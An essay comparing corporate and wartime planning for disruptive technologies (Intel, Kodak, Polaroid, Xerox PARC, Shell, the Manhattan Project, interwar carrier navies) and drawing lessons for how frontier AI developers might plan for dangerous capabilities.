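Intel introduced its first DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, in 1970. Around the same time, its engineers designed a microprocessor, a computer's central processor on one chip, for a Japanese calculator company. In the early 1980s, executives still thought of Intel as a memory company. Intel's president, Andrew Grove, wrote in his memoir that most memory developers worked in a new building in Oregon, while the microprocessor designers had a corner of an older factory (quoted in Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment*).

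When its factories were full, Intel's rule was to give capacity first to the product with the highest profit margin per wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. Then Japanese companies cut the price of memory, so Intel earned less from each memory wafer. In a hypothetical example, a factory can process 1,000 wafers a month and customers always want 800 wafers' worth of memory.

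| Year | Margin per memory wafer | Margin per microprocessor wafer | Microprocessor wafers ordered | Wafers used for memory | Wafers used for microprocessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $1,000 | 500 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | $600 | $1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | $600 | $1,000 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

In year 2 the factory earns $800,000 a month, compared with $680,000 if managers had kept the old split out of loyalty to the official strategy. By year 3 memory takes up a tenth of the factory, although nobody has decided to leave the memory business. Managers can apply the rule without having any opinion about the future of computers.

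Intel's sales of microprocessors and related chips overtook its memory sales in about 1981. Its share of the DRAM market, once more than 80 per cent, was 2 or 3 per cent by 1984 (Rumelt, *Intel's Fall From Grace*). Yet at the end of that year its executives still considered DRAMs critical (Burgelman, 2005, *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*). In mid-1985 Grove asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memories. The company told its staff about the exit on 10 October (The Chip Letter, *Intel's Transformation 2.0*).

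Research spending had not shifted away from memory chips as factory production had, because Intel's margin rule did not cover it. Even after Intel decided to leave the memory business, the manager Grove appointed to close it persuaded him to let the developers finish their current products. Grove later admitted that both men knew Intel had no plans to sell those products. Customers were less attached to Intel's memory chips, and most had already found other suppliers.

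Historians disagree about how much the rule explains. *Fading Memories* (Burgelman, 1994) argues that middle managers in effect chose to leave DRAMs when they allocated the factories in 1983 and 1984, and that Moore and Grove later endorsed the choice. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) objects that accounts of Intel's recovery have neglected manufacturing. In 1986 about 75 per cent of the chips on a Japanese production line worked, compared with 60 per cent on an American one. Intel copied Japanese methods and made its factories identical to one another, which Lécuyer considers necessary for the recovery, though not its only cause. Moore's biographers emphasise Intel's decision to be the only supplier of its 386 microprocessor, which let it control the price.

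These explanations are compatible with Burgelman's account of how Intel left memory. But executives ordered the manufacturing reform and made the 386 decision, so Intel's later success owed a good deal to their planning.

Burgelman acknowledged that Intel might have been lucky, since its factories could at first switch fairly easily between kinds of chip. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* tested the rule in a computer simulation of a company loosely based on Intel. In one set of runs, the company had $83 million of assets in its old business, $17 million in its new one and $25 million to spare. It allocated its official budget purely by profit. The company adapted when it put 30 per cent of the spare money into the new business. At 80 per cent, the losses weakened the old business too early, and at 1 per cent, the new business grew too slowly.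 The simulated company needed the profit rule to adapt, but the rule was not enough. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it weakens the case for crediting the rule alone.

Intel's later history is more direct evidence against the rule of favouring high-margin products. Burgelman thinks worry about lowering its average margin helped keep Intel out of chips for the iPhone. Such a rule will move a company towards a new product that is already profitable and away from one whose margins look low at first.

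Like Intel's wafers, computing power at a frontier developer is scarce, and managers can quickly move it between uses. A monthly record of who got it might therefore show a change of direction before any published plan did. But Intel's rule measured margins, which were a reasonable guide to what was good for Intel, and nobody outside the company was in danger if it took four years to notice what its factories were doing. An AI capability, however, can have an excellent margin and still harm people who never bought it.

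### Kodak and Polaroid

Steve Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built the first digital camera in 1975. He recalled his managers' reaction as "that's cute—but don't tell anyone about it", and *How Kodak Failed* (2018) repeats the remark. The quotation is a major reason people think Kodak failed to see the importance of digital photography.

Kodak nevertheless had a serious forecast six years later. In 1981 Vince Barabba, its head of market intelligence, studied how quickly digital photography might replace film. He concluded that it could, but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. If anything, he underestimated how long Kodak had, because film sales did not begin to fall until 2001. An executive who had sacrificed film profits to be ready by 1991 would have been right about the technology but would have waited most of a decade for customers to switch.

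Kodak invested billions of dollars in copiers, pharmaceuticals and digital photography between the 1970s and the 1990s. It also invented the colour filter that nearly every digital image sensor now uses. Yet Vinokurova (2023) notes in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* that most accounts portray a company held back by inertia, which underestimated the change and invested too little.

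Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, rejects the idea that the company lacked foresight in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016). He says managers constantly tracked how fast digital media were replacing film. From the mid-1990s, Kodak also had a separate digital division, as management experts recommended, and it won a leading share of the digital camera market.

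In Shih's view, Kodak's problem was that digital photography was a much worse business than film. Colour film had as many as 24 chemical layers, which Kodak had to apply in the dark, at exact thicknesses, to plastic moving at 300 feet a minute. Only Fuji and Agfa could seriously compete. But a good engineer could assemble a digital camera from parts on general sale, so even the market leader earned little. Smartphones then took most of the digital camera market that Kodak had won.

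The film factories were also hard to shrink. Film expires, so Kodak could not make several years' supply in one run, and it had to pay to set up the machines for each run. If setup cost $100,000, it added $1 to the cost of each roll in a run of 100,000 and $5 in a run of 20,000. Raising the price to cover this would have driven more photographers to digital cameras.

Shih has an obvious interest in presenting his own division as successful. He can also testify only about what managers knew after he joined, and by then the ten years that Barabba thought they had were already over. A reader who had worked on Kodak's digital imaging from 1983 to 1997 replied to Shih's article that the years before 1997 were the ones that mattered. By Shih's own account, managers expected digital cameras to replace film cameras but did not fully recognise that people would stop printing their photographs. Kodak's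 retail partners made much of their money from that printing.

The most important belief at Polaroid was that the company should sell instant cameras cheaply and make its profit on the film, much as a razor company does on blades. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how this belief affected Polaroid's response to digital imaging. Research went ahead, and by 1992 engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera. But senior managers saw little sense in a camera that used no film, and Polaroid did not sell one until 1996, when it faced many competitors.

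Tripsas and Gavetti use Polaroid's case to argue that managers' beliefs determine where a company searches for new products and which skills it acquires. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that a different belief would have saved Polaroid. Shih's experience at Kodak suggests that Polaroid's managers were right about the poor profits in digital cameras, so the company might have failed even if it had launched one four years earlier.

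Like Kodak, frontier developers have insiders who forecast, with approximate dates, a technology that could upend their own work. Anthropic's Roadmap gave such a forecast for automated research. Kodak's experience suggests that a forecast like this is of limited use until executives decide what they would give up because of it, and when. The economics differ, though. Few companies can currently train a frontier model, which in that respect makes it more like film than a digital camera. Unlike Kodak, which had little reason to hurry, frontier developers therefore have little reason to slow down.

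### Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto

In 1970 Peter McColough, the chief executive of Xerox, set up the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). He expected the growth of copiers to slow and wanted Xerox to lead in handling information of every kind. Within a decade the laboratory had developed personal computers with graphical displays, the laser printer and Ethernet, which connects computers in an office. In the standard account, Xerox failed to understand what it had and let Apple, Microsoft and others take the profits.

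Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, offer a more sympathetic explanation, beginning with the Model 914, the copier that made Xerox rich. It cost about $2,000 to make, when a typical office copier sold for $300. Consultants told IBM that the 914 had no future in offices. Xerox leased it for $95 a month, including 2,000 copies, and charged 4 cents for each extra copy.

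An office that made 100 copies on each of 20 working days would have paid only the $95 monthly fee, and Xerox would have needed 21 months to recover the cost of the machine. But customers averaged about 2,000 copies a day, or 40,000 a month. Of these, 38,000 were above the monthly allowance, which brought the bill to $95 + $1,520 = $1,615. At that rate, Xerox recovered the cost of a machine in less than six weeks, before servicing costs. Its managers learned from this to value whatever made customers print more pages.

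They therefore understood the laser printer immediately. Xerox began selling a fast one in 1977, using the methods it had developed for copiers, and the printer grew into a large and profitable business. Its success is evidence against the claim that Xerox got nothing from its laboratory.

Xerox also sold personal computers, but it sold them the way it sold copiers. In 1981 it introduced the Star, a workstation priced at $16,995. A system for three users, with the network and a shared printer, cost more than $100,000, and customers could not add equipment or software from other companies. Xerox's managers had recognised the technology but assumed its buyers would be large corporations that wanted everything from one supplier.

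Several of the laboratory's researchers disagreed and left. Robert Metcalfe, who had invented Ethernet, founded 3Com in 1979 and licensed Xerox's patents for $1,000. Xerox stood to benefit, since it wanted other companies' computers to connect to its printers. Adobe's founders spent more than a year trying to persuade Xerox to let other manufacturers use its software for describing printed pages. The head of the printing division could not see how Xerox would make money by giving the software away.

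Chesbrough identified 35 companies that grew out of Xerox's laboratories over two decades, and studied six of them with Rosenbloom. Four succeeded, most of them after abandoning Xerox's way of doing business. Metaphor kept Xerox's approach, selling complete systems through its own sales force, and IBM eventually bought the company for less than its investors had put in. LiveWorks never found a profitable way to sell its electronic whiteboards and closed in 1997. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose the six to illustrate different approaches and presented their conclusions as hypotheses, so the cases don't show how often changing the business model leads to success.

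In June 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at about $17 billion, Adobe at more than $15 billion and Xerox at $13 billion. These figures make Xerox's loss look bigger than it was. 3Com still owned most of Palm, a maker of handheld computers that had nothing to do with Ethernet, and technology shares were extraordinarily expensive. Adobe's founders had also planned at first to sell complete publishing systems, as Xerox would have done, but changed their minds after Steve Jobs of Apple told them he wanted only the software. Much of the value came from decisions people made after leaving Xerox, and there is little reason to think they would have made the same decisions if they had stayed.

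Chesbrough still blames Xerox for part of the loss. In *Graceful exits and missed opportunities* (2002), his history of the spin-offs, he argues that Xerox used them to withdraw from areas it considered marginal and so gave up the chance to profit from its own research. Xerox could have kept a share in them, as it did in Documentum, a later spin-off. When Documentum went public in 1996, Xerox owned more than 30 per cent of the company, which the market valued at $323 million.

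PARC resembles a separate planning unit at a frontier developer, in that its staff foresaw more than the product divisions did but had no authority over what they sold. It had the generous budget that Superalignment lacked, which suggests that money alone is not enough either. One large difference is that Metcalfe could start again with $1 million from investors, whereas researchers who leave a frontier developer need a great deal of computing power to pursue their ideas. Some find it, as Amodei and Clark did when they left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic. The consequences for the public may also differ. When other companies took up Xerox's inventions, its shareholders lost and almost everyone else gained, but that would not be true if a dangerous capability spread.

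### Shell's scenarios

Royal Dutch Shell's planners worked in a central unit in London, with direct access to the managing directors who jointly ran the company. Pierre Wack, previously head of planning at Shell's French business, joined the unit to interest senior executives in its work, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). He and his colleague Ted Newland wrote scenarios, which were detailed, plausible stories about how the world around Shell might change.

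Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, explained why Shell wanted an alternative to forecasts. Forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, and people had come to rely on them. They failed when the basic conditions of business changed, which was when companies most needed a warning.

His first attempts did not help much. The consultancy Rohrbeck Heger quotes his example of a set of scenarios in which oil costs $20 or $40 a barrel. Managers learn from these only that the price is uncertain, which they already know. So the planners studied the people who would make the decisions. Some Gulf governments were earning more from oil than they could usefully spend, and had good reason to leave more of it in the ground. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* summarises the conclusion that power was passing from the buyers of oil to the sellers.

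In 1972 Shell's planners asked what would have to happen for oil to stay cheap and plentiful, as most managers assumed it would. Explorers would have to find enormous new fields, the producing countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supplies. Pierre Wack, one of the planners, called these conditions miracles. A manager who wanted to keep the old assumptions now had to explain why every one of the miracles would happen. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut their output, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

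In a history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) says its decision makers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined the worst. An admiring account in the magazine strategy+business goes further, crediting scenario planning with alerting Shell's managing directors in advance to the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union.

A list like this is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because planners who write one scenario in which the oil price rises, one in which it falls and one in which it hardly moves will always have one that roughly fits. A better test is whether the managers acted on the right scenario before they knew which one was right.

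There is little evidence that scenario planning changed Shell's decisions or improved its results. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* repeats the common claim that Shell rose from seventh to second among the large oil companies, but notes that scholars dispute whether scenarios were the cause. A company's rank also depended on where its oil fields lay and which governments nationalised them. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), an otherwise admiring profile of the Shell planner Pierre Wack, says he struggled for 12 years to produce scenarios that would change how Shell's managers thought. If it took that long, the 1972 presentations can hardly have transformed the whole company by the following autumn. The most convincing evidence would be a refinery or tanker order that Shell cancelled before the oil shock of October 1973 while its competitors went ahead with theirs.

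The historical study *Ghost in a Shell* (2020) gives a different reason for the scenarios. Oil companies in the 1970s faced environmental criticism from Western consumers and new demands from producing countries, and the study proposes that multinationals took up scenario thinking to protect their interests and manage society's expectations of them. If so, the scenarios could have been very useful to Shell without improving its investment decisions. Both explanations can be true, since a story that prepares managers for a crisis can also help them influence how officials and customers see it.

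Shell's arrangement would be the easiest of the historical ones for an AI developer to copy. A few planners could ask executives what would have to be true for a rival not to automate AI research first, or for a stolen model to do little harm. But Shell was planning for events that other people would cause, and imagining an oil crisis did not make one more likely. A frontier developer is planning partly for its own behaviour, and executives who spend a day imagining that a competitor wins the race may become determined to go faster.

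### Why these cases became famous

Managers did not choose these companies as examples at random. The management scholar Jerker Denrell argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that people mostly study survivors, which can make a risky practice look wise even if it does not improve performance on average.

Suppose 100 cautious companies each end up worth $1 billion. Another 100 bet everything on a new technology, and half of them end up worth $2 billion while the rest disappear. The average is $1 billion in both groups. Somebody who looks only at the surviving companies will find that the bold ones are worth twice as much as the cautious ones, and may recommend boldness for that reason.

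Denrell also observes, in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2004), that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it did not. Intel lost $173 million in 1986, the year after it abandoned memory chips. If the personal computer market had collapsed that year, its decision might now be a standard example of a company giving up its main strength.

IBM has been cited as both a bad example and a good one. In 1993, Burgelman cited it as a company that had stifled new ideas from below, in Stanford University News Service's *Balancing tradition with innovation main task for managers*. Two decades later, Shih praised IBM for how efficiently it had left its old businesses, beginning in the early 1990s. Both men may be right about different parts of a very large company, but a reader who knew only one account would draw a much simpler lesson.

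Including Kodak and Xerox does not fully correct the bias towards success, because their failures are famous for being so large. Many companies must have ignored an internal warning about a new technology and been right, because the technology came to nothing. Nobody teaches those cases, so we can't tell from Kodak's history how often executives should have acted on a forecast like Barabba's.

Historians can reduce the problem by choosing companies before looking at their results. Kodak, Fuji and Agfa all made colour film, and Fuji did much better by applying its skill in chemistry and coating to other products. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies to Turn Adversity into Profits* similarly compares Intel with Micron and Texas Instruments after American companies lost their lead in memory chips. Micron stayed in memory and survived, so leaving was not the only way to survive. Three companies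 are too few for statistics, but comparing three from the same industry is fairer than comparing a famous success with a famous failure from a different one.

A single well-documented case can still disprove a general claim. Kodak's history shows that a company can have an early forecast, a separate division and a leading product, and still fail. Intel's shows that a company's real strategy can change years before its official one. If the records survive, the cases can also show in detail how something happened, and production schedules are better evidence for this than memoirs. The cases cannot show how much a separate unit or a scenario team improves a company's chances, because nobody knows how many companies had one but neither became famous nor went bankrupt.

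Success in these histories, as in the research on planning, means success for the company. None of the executives in these cases had to consider that the public might be better off if they held the technology back.

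## How the atomic bomb project and the interwar navies planned

Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the scientists who worked on the weapon asked officials whether the world would be safer if their government held it back. They did not persuade the officials. The American and British navies had more time, with about twenty years between the world wars to work out how aircraft would change battles at sea. Neither technology depended on a market, so low profit margins and loyal customers can't explain who planned well.

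### Who was supposed to think about the bomb

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, from September 1942. At its height it employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. Workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes the project's coloured badges. Leading scientists wore white and generally knew the purpose of the project, while construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue and knew their own part.

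Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, insisted on weekly scientific discussions because he thought staff could not otherwise solve the hardest problems. These discussions were the main exception to the secrecy, and they also served the engineering. Physicists with white badges could talk freely about how the bomb would work, but nobody there was assigned to consider how it would affect international politics.

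Very few people anywhere were assigned to this planning. In autumn 1941 President Roosevelt appointed five men to advise him on atomic policy, including his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the scientific administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant (Stimson, 1947, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*). On 9 October that year, Roosevelt and Bush discussed postwar control of the technology "at some length", but the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* records no follow-up. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, an interviewer later asked Groves how often Roosevelt had enquired about the project, and Groves replied that he did not know whether Roosevelt ever had.

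### Five attempts to plan

Scientists and officials made at least five serious attempts to plan for the consequences of the atomic bomb before the project first tested one, in the Trinity explosion of 16 July 1945.

| Attempt | Date | Days before Trinity | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niels Bohr's memorandum | 3 July 1944 | 378 | Won him a meeting with Roosevelt, who then agreed to have him investigated |
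| Bush and Conant's memorandum | 30 September 1944 | 289 | Influenced Stimson and helped lead to the Interim Committee |
| Jeffries report | 18 November 1944 | 240 | Nothing visible in policy |
| Interim Committee's first meeting | 9 May 1945 | 68 | Led to recommendations on how to use the bomb, public statements and a draft law |
| Franck Report | 11 June 1945 | 35 | Prompted a second look at a demonstration, with the same answer |

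Bohr, a Danish physicist and Nobel laureate, learned of the project after escaping from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943. He expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down and an arms race to follow. *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950) quotes his warning that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He wanted the allies to consult one another about controlling the weapon before anyone used it. Churchill listened with obvious irritation in May 1944. Roosevelt was encouraging in August and promised to raise the matter with Churchill.

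Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, that September. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code name for the bomb project, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb as a step towards an international agreement. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr, whom they suspected of being a security risk. Roosevelt showed the document to none of his advisers. After he died, American officials had no authenticated text of it, so Churchill sent them a photograph of the British copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

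Bush was alarmed by what he learned at the White House on 22 September. Three days later, in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he wrote that Roosevelt seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through". Bush and Conant then prepared their own analysis for Stimson. They estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

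Bush and Conant also tried an indirect approach. *Biological Warfare* (2012), a post by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes how they worked openly that October on rules for biological weapons, secretly aiming to test the kind of controls they would recommend for the bomb. This was an ingenious way to plan despite the secrecy, but it was slow given that the bomb was nine months away.

The Jeffries report came from the project's laboratory in Chicago, which had finished much of its wartime work and had time to think about the future. A committee under Zay Jeffries, a scientist at General Electric, wrote mostly about research and the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It also warned that other countries would acquire the weapon and called for international control. One of its members, the physicist James Franck, returned to the subject seven months later.

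### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy. It first met on 9 May 1945, the day after victory in Europe. The scientists had started the work mainly because they feared a German bomb, but the committee's purpose was not to reconsider the project after Germany's defeat.

On 31 May the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists the objections: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and the weapon would lose its power to shock. The committee recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, later dissented from the decision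 to give no warning.

Scientists in Chicago heard about the committee's conclusions on 2 June, and a group under Franck wrote a reply within days. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, considered what the government should do if international control was possible and what it should do if it was not:

1. If nations could agree to control the bomb, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. The United States should demonstrate the weapon to other countries on a desert or barren island.
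2. If they could not agree, an arms race would begin as soon as the world knew the bomb worked. The United States would need another five or six years to build a substantial stockpile, so it should delay the start of the race and let other countries guess.

Either way, they argued, the government should not hurry to bomb Japan. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on a forecast about diplomacy. But it leaves officials with a difficult choice, since a demonstration would help if diplomacy could work and start the arms race if it could not. The Interim Committee's objections about prisoners and the plane had little force against a test on American territory, though the risk of failure and the loss of surprise still applied.

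Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Arthur Compton reviewed the question for the committee. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they said they saw no technical demonstration likely to end the war, but claimed no special competence in the political and military problems. The committee confirmed its advice on 21 June. At the scientists' urging, it also recommended that President Truman tell the Soviet Union about the weapon and perhaps suggest later talks.

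At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force, and did not mention talks. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Secrecy had therefore prevented most of the Americans who might have planned for the bomb from knowing about it, but had not hidden it from the government they were most worried about.

Dissent had become risky by then. In early July, Szilard, who had worked on the Franck Report, was circulating a petition about the bomb. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* describes how Groves wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser looking for grounds to act against Szilard. A military censor also edited the Franck Report. The scientists had objected to leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone", and the censor changed the phrase to refer to considerations of military tactics.

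### Too late, or already decided?

Historians disagree about whether these efforts came too late or whether the leaders had considered the question and made a choice. Stimson defended the choice after the war, writing that the Interim Committee had carefully considered alternatives such as a detailed advance warning. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) quotes the historians Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin as finding that Truman made "a real decision" because he chose between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein counters that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb.

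Wellerstein goes further in his book *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), describing the project Truman inherited as "essentially self-sustaining" (quoted in Ross 2026, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*). Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945. Groves brought a 23-page report stating that Japan was and always had been the expected target. The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Truman complained that he did not like reading papers.

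Truman may also have misunderstood what was about to happen. Stimson persuaded him to remove Kyoto, the old capital, from the list of targets, and Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one", but Hiroshima was a city. A telegram to Truman's party on 24 July, which is among the documents Wellerstein has collected, gave expected dates of around 6 August for one bomb of the tested type and around 24 August for a second. It left out the uranium bomb, a different design that would be ready at nearly the same time. Someone who read only the telegram could reasonably have expected one attack and then a pause of more than two weeks. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

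The next day, Truman barred further atomic attacks without his express approval. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. This was probably the most lasting change made that summer, since later presidents kept the authority for themselves. But he made the rule because he had seen the consequences, which the planners had tried to describe in advance.

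The disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate the bomb's use from its control after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill did decide about control, however hastily, when they rejected an international approach at Hyde Park ten months before Trinity. They were less definite about use, writing only that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against Japan. There is little sign that such consideration followed. The Interim Committee briefly considered a demonstration, but it discussed how to use the bomb much more than whether to use it.

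Lateness can't be the whole explanation, because Bohr had raised the issue more than a year before the test and got the firmest refusal. The plans could also be changed. Stimson had Kyoto taken off the target list after the military had made it a leading target, because he was secretary of war and had the president's support. Franck was a Nobel laureate with a careful argument, but he had no such position.

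The planners predicted the timing of the Soviet bomb more accurately than Groves, who ran the project. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. Bush and Conant estimated three or four, as did Franck's group. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Trinity.

### Learning to use aircraft carriers

By contrast, a navy planning for aircraft in the 1920s had plenty of time and many people who could discuss the question, but no battle between carriers to learn from.

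Britain started ahead, completing HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918. But that same year the government merged the navy's air service with the army's to form the Royal Air Force, and most of the navy's experienced airmen became air force officers. The Royal Navy kept the ships, while the Air Ministry supplied the aircraft and controlled much of the training and many of the careers.

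The United States left naval aviation with the navy. In 1921 Congress gave the navy a Bureau of Aeronautics, which was responsible for designing and buying aircraft and strongly influenced who flew them. Its first chief, Rear Admiral William Moffett, ran it until he died in an airship crash in 1933. He had commanded a battleship, so other senior officers could not easily dismiss him as an enthusiast who didn't understand the fleet.

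Officers at the Naval War College in Rhode Island played war games with carriers that the navy did not yet have, moving model fleets across a floor and using rules to estimate the damage. Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles argue in *American and British Aircraft Carrier Development, 1919–1941* (1999) that these games taught officers the importance of launching many planes quickly. Battleships fire at each other continuously, but aircraft deliver most of their damage in one attack, so the side that gets more planes into the air first may destroy the other's carriers before they can strike back.

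Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and applied this on the experimental carrier Langley. His crews parked planes at the front of the deck, behind a barrier, so the next plane could land without waiting for the last one to be taken down to the hangar. If each landing took four minutes with the trip to the hangar and one minute without it, recovering 30 aircraft would take two hours by the slower method and half an hour by the faster one. Reeves roughly tripled the number of aircraft Langley operated, from about 14 to more than 40. British carriers mostly kept the slower method until shortly before the Second World War.

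From 1923 to 1940 the American navy also held large exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems, in which one part of the fleet tried to defeat another. In January 1929 Reeves took the new carrier Saratoga away from the slower battleships and launched dozens of aircraft in a mock attack on the Panama Canal. The umpires ruled that the attack had succeeded, but also that the other side had sunk the Saratoga. Both supporters and sceptics of aviation could therefore cite the exercise as evidence for their views.

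The exercises changed what the navy built. A 1922 treaty limited its carriers to a total of 135,000 tons. Saratoga and her sister ship Lexington counted for 33,000 tons each, which left 69,000. The navy first intended to build five small carriers of 13,800 tons each, partly because more decks would let it launch more planes at once. It ordered one, the Ranger, before it had much experience with the two large carriers. Operating them then showed the value of size and speed, particularly in rough seas, so the navy used 40,000 of the remaining tons for two ships bigger than the Ranger, the Yorktown and the Enterprise. Both fought at Midway in 1942, where American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

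This was good planning, but it didn't fully predict how the war would be fought. The umpires had to guess how many bombs would hit, and until late 1941 most American admirals expected battleships to decide a war with Japan. But the navy had prepared its carriers and trained its people well enough to abandon that view quickly when Japan disabled much of its battle line at Pearl Harbor.

### Outside pressure or a path to promotion

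The political scientist Barry Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces rarely make major changes by themselves, because they prefer familiar methods and protect their independence. Civilians intervene when a foreign threat grows, often with help from dissenting officers who supply the expertise politicians lack. His best example is British air defence in the late 1930s, when ministers insisted on fighters although the air force preferred bombers.

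Stephen Rosen disagrees in *Winning the Next War* (1991), arguing that dissenters usually fail because other officers see them as disloyal. In his view, an armed force changes in peacetime when respected senior officers develop a new idea of how to win and create a route to promotion for younger officers who practise it. The change takes roughly a generation because the younger officers have to rise high enough to command.

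The development of American carriers fits Rosen's account well. Moffett had the standing that the account calls for, and he worked to ensure that flying did not end an officer's career. A 1926 law reserved command of carriers and naval air stations for qualified aviators or observers, which gave ambitious officers a reason to train in aviation. Ernest King, who led the navy in the Second World War, qualified as a pilot in his late forties. Britain offered its naval officers no comparable route to command, and by the 1930s few of its admirals had experience in the air.

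But outsiders created much of what Moffett used. Congress established the bureau and passed the 1926 law. The army aviator Billy Mitchell had also frightened the navy by sinking a captured German battleship in a 1921 bombing test and campaigning for a single air force. Many admirals with little enthusiasm for aircraft preferred a naval bureau to losing aviation altogether. Posen's theory is less helpful in explaining why the bureau then worked, and Mitchell, who wanted to take the navy's aircraft away, was hardly a naval dissenter with civilian backing.

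Britain complicates Posen's account further, because civilian intervention in 1918 helped to cause the problem. Ministers partly repaired it in 1937 by deciding to return naval aviation to the Admiralty, which took full control in May 1939, less than four months before the war. Outside intervention can evidently help or harm an organisation. In these two countries, the result depended on whether it left the people who understood aircraft with authority over ships, budgets and careers.

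Two navies are too few to show how much the promotion path contributed. The United States expected to cross the Pacific, where it would have few airfields. Britain expected to fight partly within reach of land-based bombers and chose armoured carriers that held fewer planes. It also had less money and several ageing ships that used up its treaty allowance. British carrier crews could still be very effective, as when 21 nearly obsolete biplanes crippled three Italian battleships at Taranto in 1940. Divided control probably held Britain back but did not make good planning impossible.

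### How far the comparison with AI goes

Groves worked only for the American state, under a wartime deadline. He had no product to sell and no shareholders, and only a few people could authorise the use of the bomb. Frontier developers are private companies that compete for customers and staff, and they have released most of their models to the public within months. No single company could stop AI development in the way a president could stop the atomic attacks with an order. The closest recent parallel is the discovery of weaknesses in cryptography, which OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the government and kept largely secret.

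Competition makes restraint harder for an AI company than it was for the American government in 1945, which had no rival close to a working bomb. But AI researchers who disagree with their employer can publish, resign or join a competitor, whereas Szilard would have risked prosecution by publishing what he knew. A developer that restricts its most capable models to a few employees loses some of this advantage, because the people best able to foresee the consequences may be unable to study the models.

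For an AI developer, the most relevant part of the bomb's history is that the project continued after Germany, the original reason for it, had surrendered. A company that justifies its speed by pointing to a dangerous rival could decide beforehand what it will do if that rival falls behind. Otherwise, its staff may find another reason to keep going, as those on the bomb project did with Japan. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay when it has a clear lead is a limited version of such a decision.

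The navies offer more practical lessons because they planned in peacetime and could repeat their experiments. A Fleet Problem tested the admirals' decisions as well as the equipment, against an opponent who wanted to win. AI developers already pay people to attack their models, but fewer exercises seem to test how long a warning takes to reach the chief executive. Such an exercise would be most useful if it could change what the company built next, as the naval exercises did with carriers.

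Outsiders could also apply Rosen's theory by checking career records to see whether people who plan for dangerous capabilities go on to run research, products or budgets. Most leaders of OpenAI's closed planning units left the company. Jack Clark already had influence at Anthropic before he took charge of the Anthropic Institute, much as Moffett had commanded a battleship before he took charge of aircraft. Knowing where the Institute's junior staff work in five years would be more informative.
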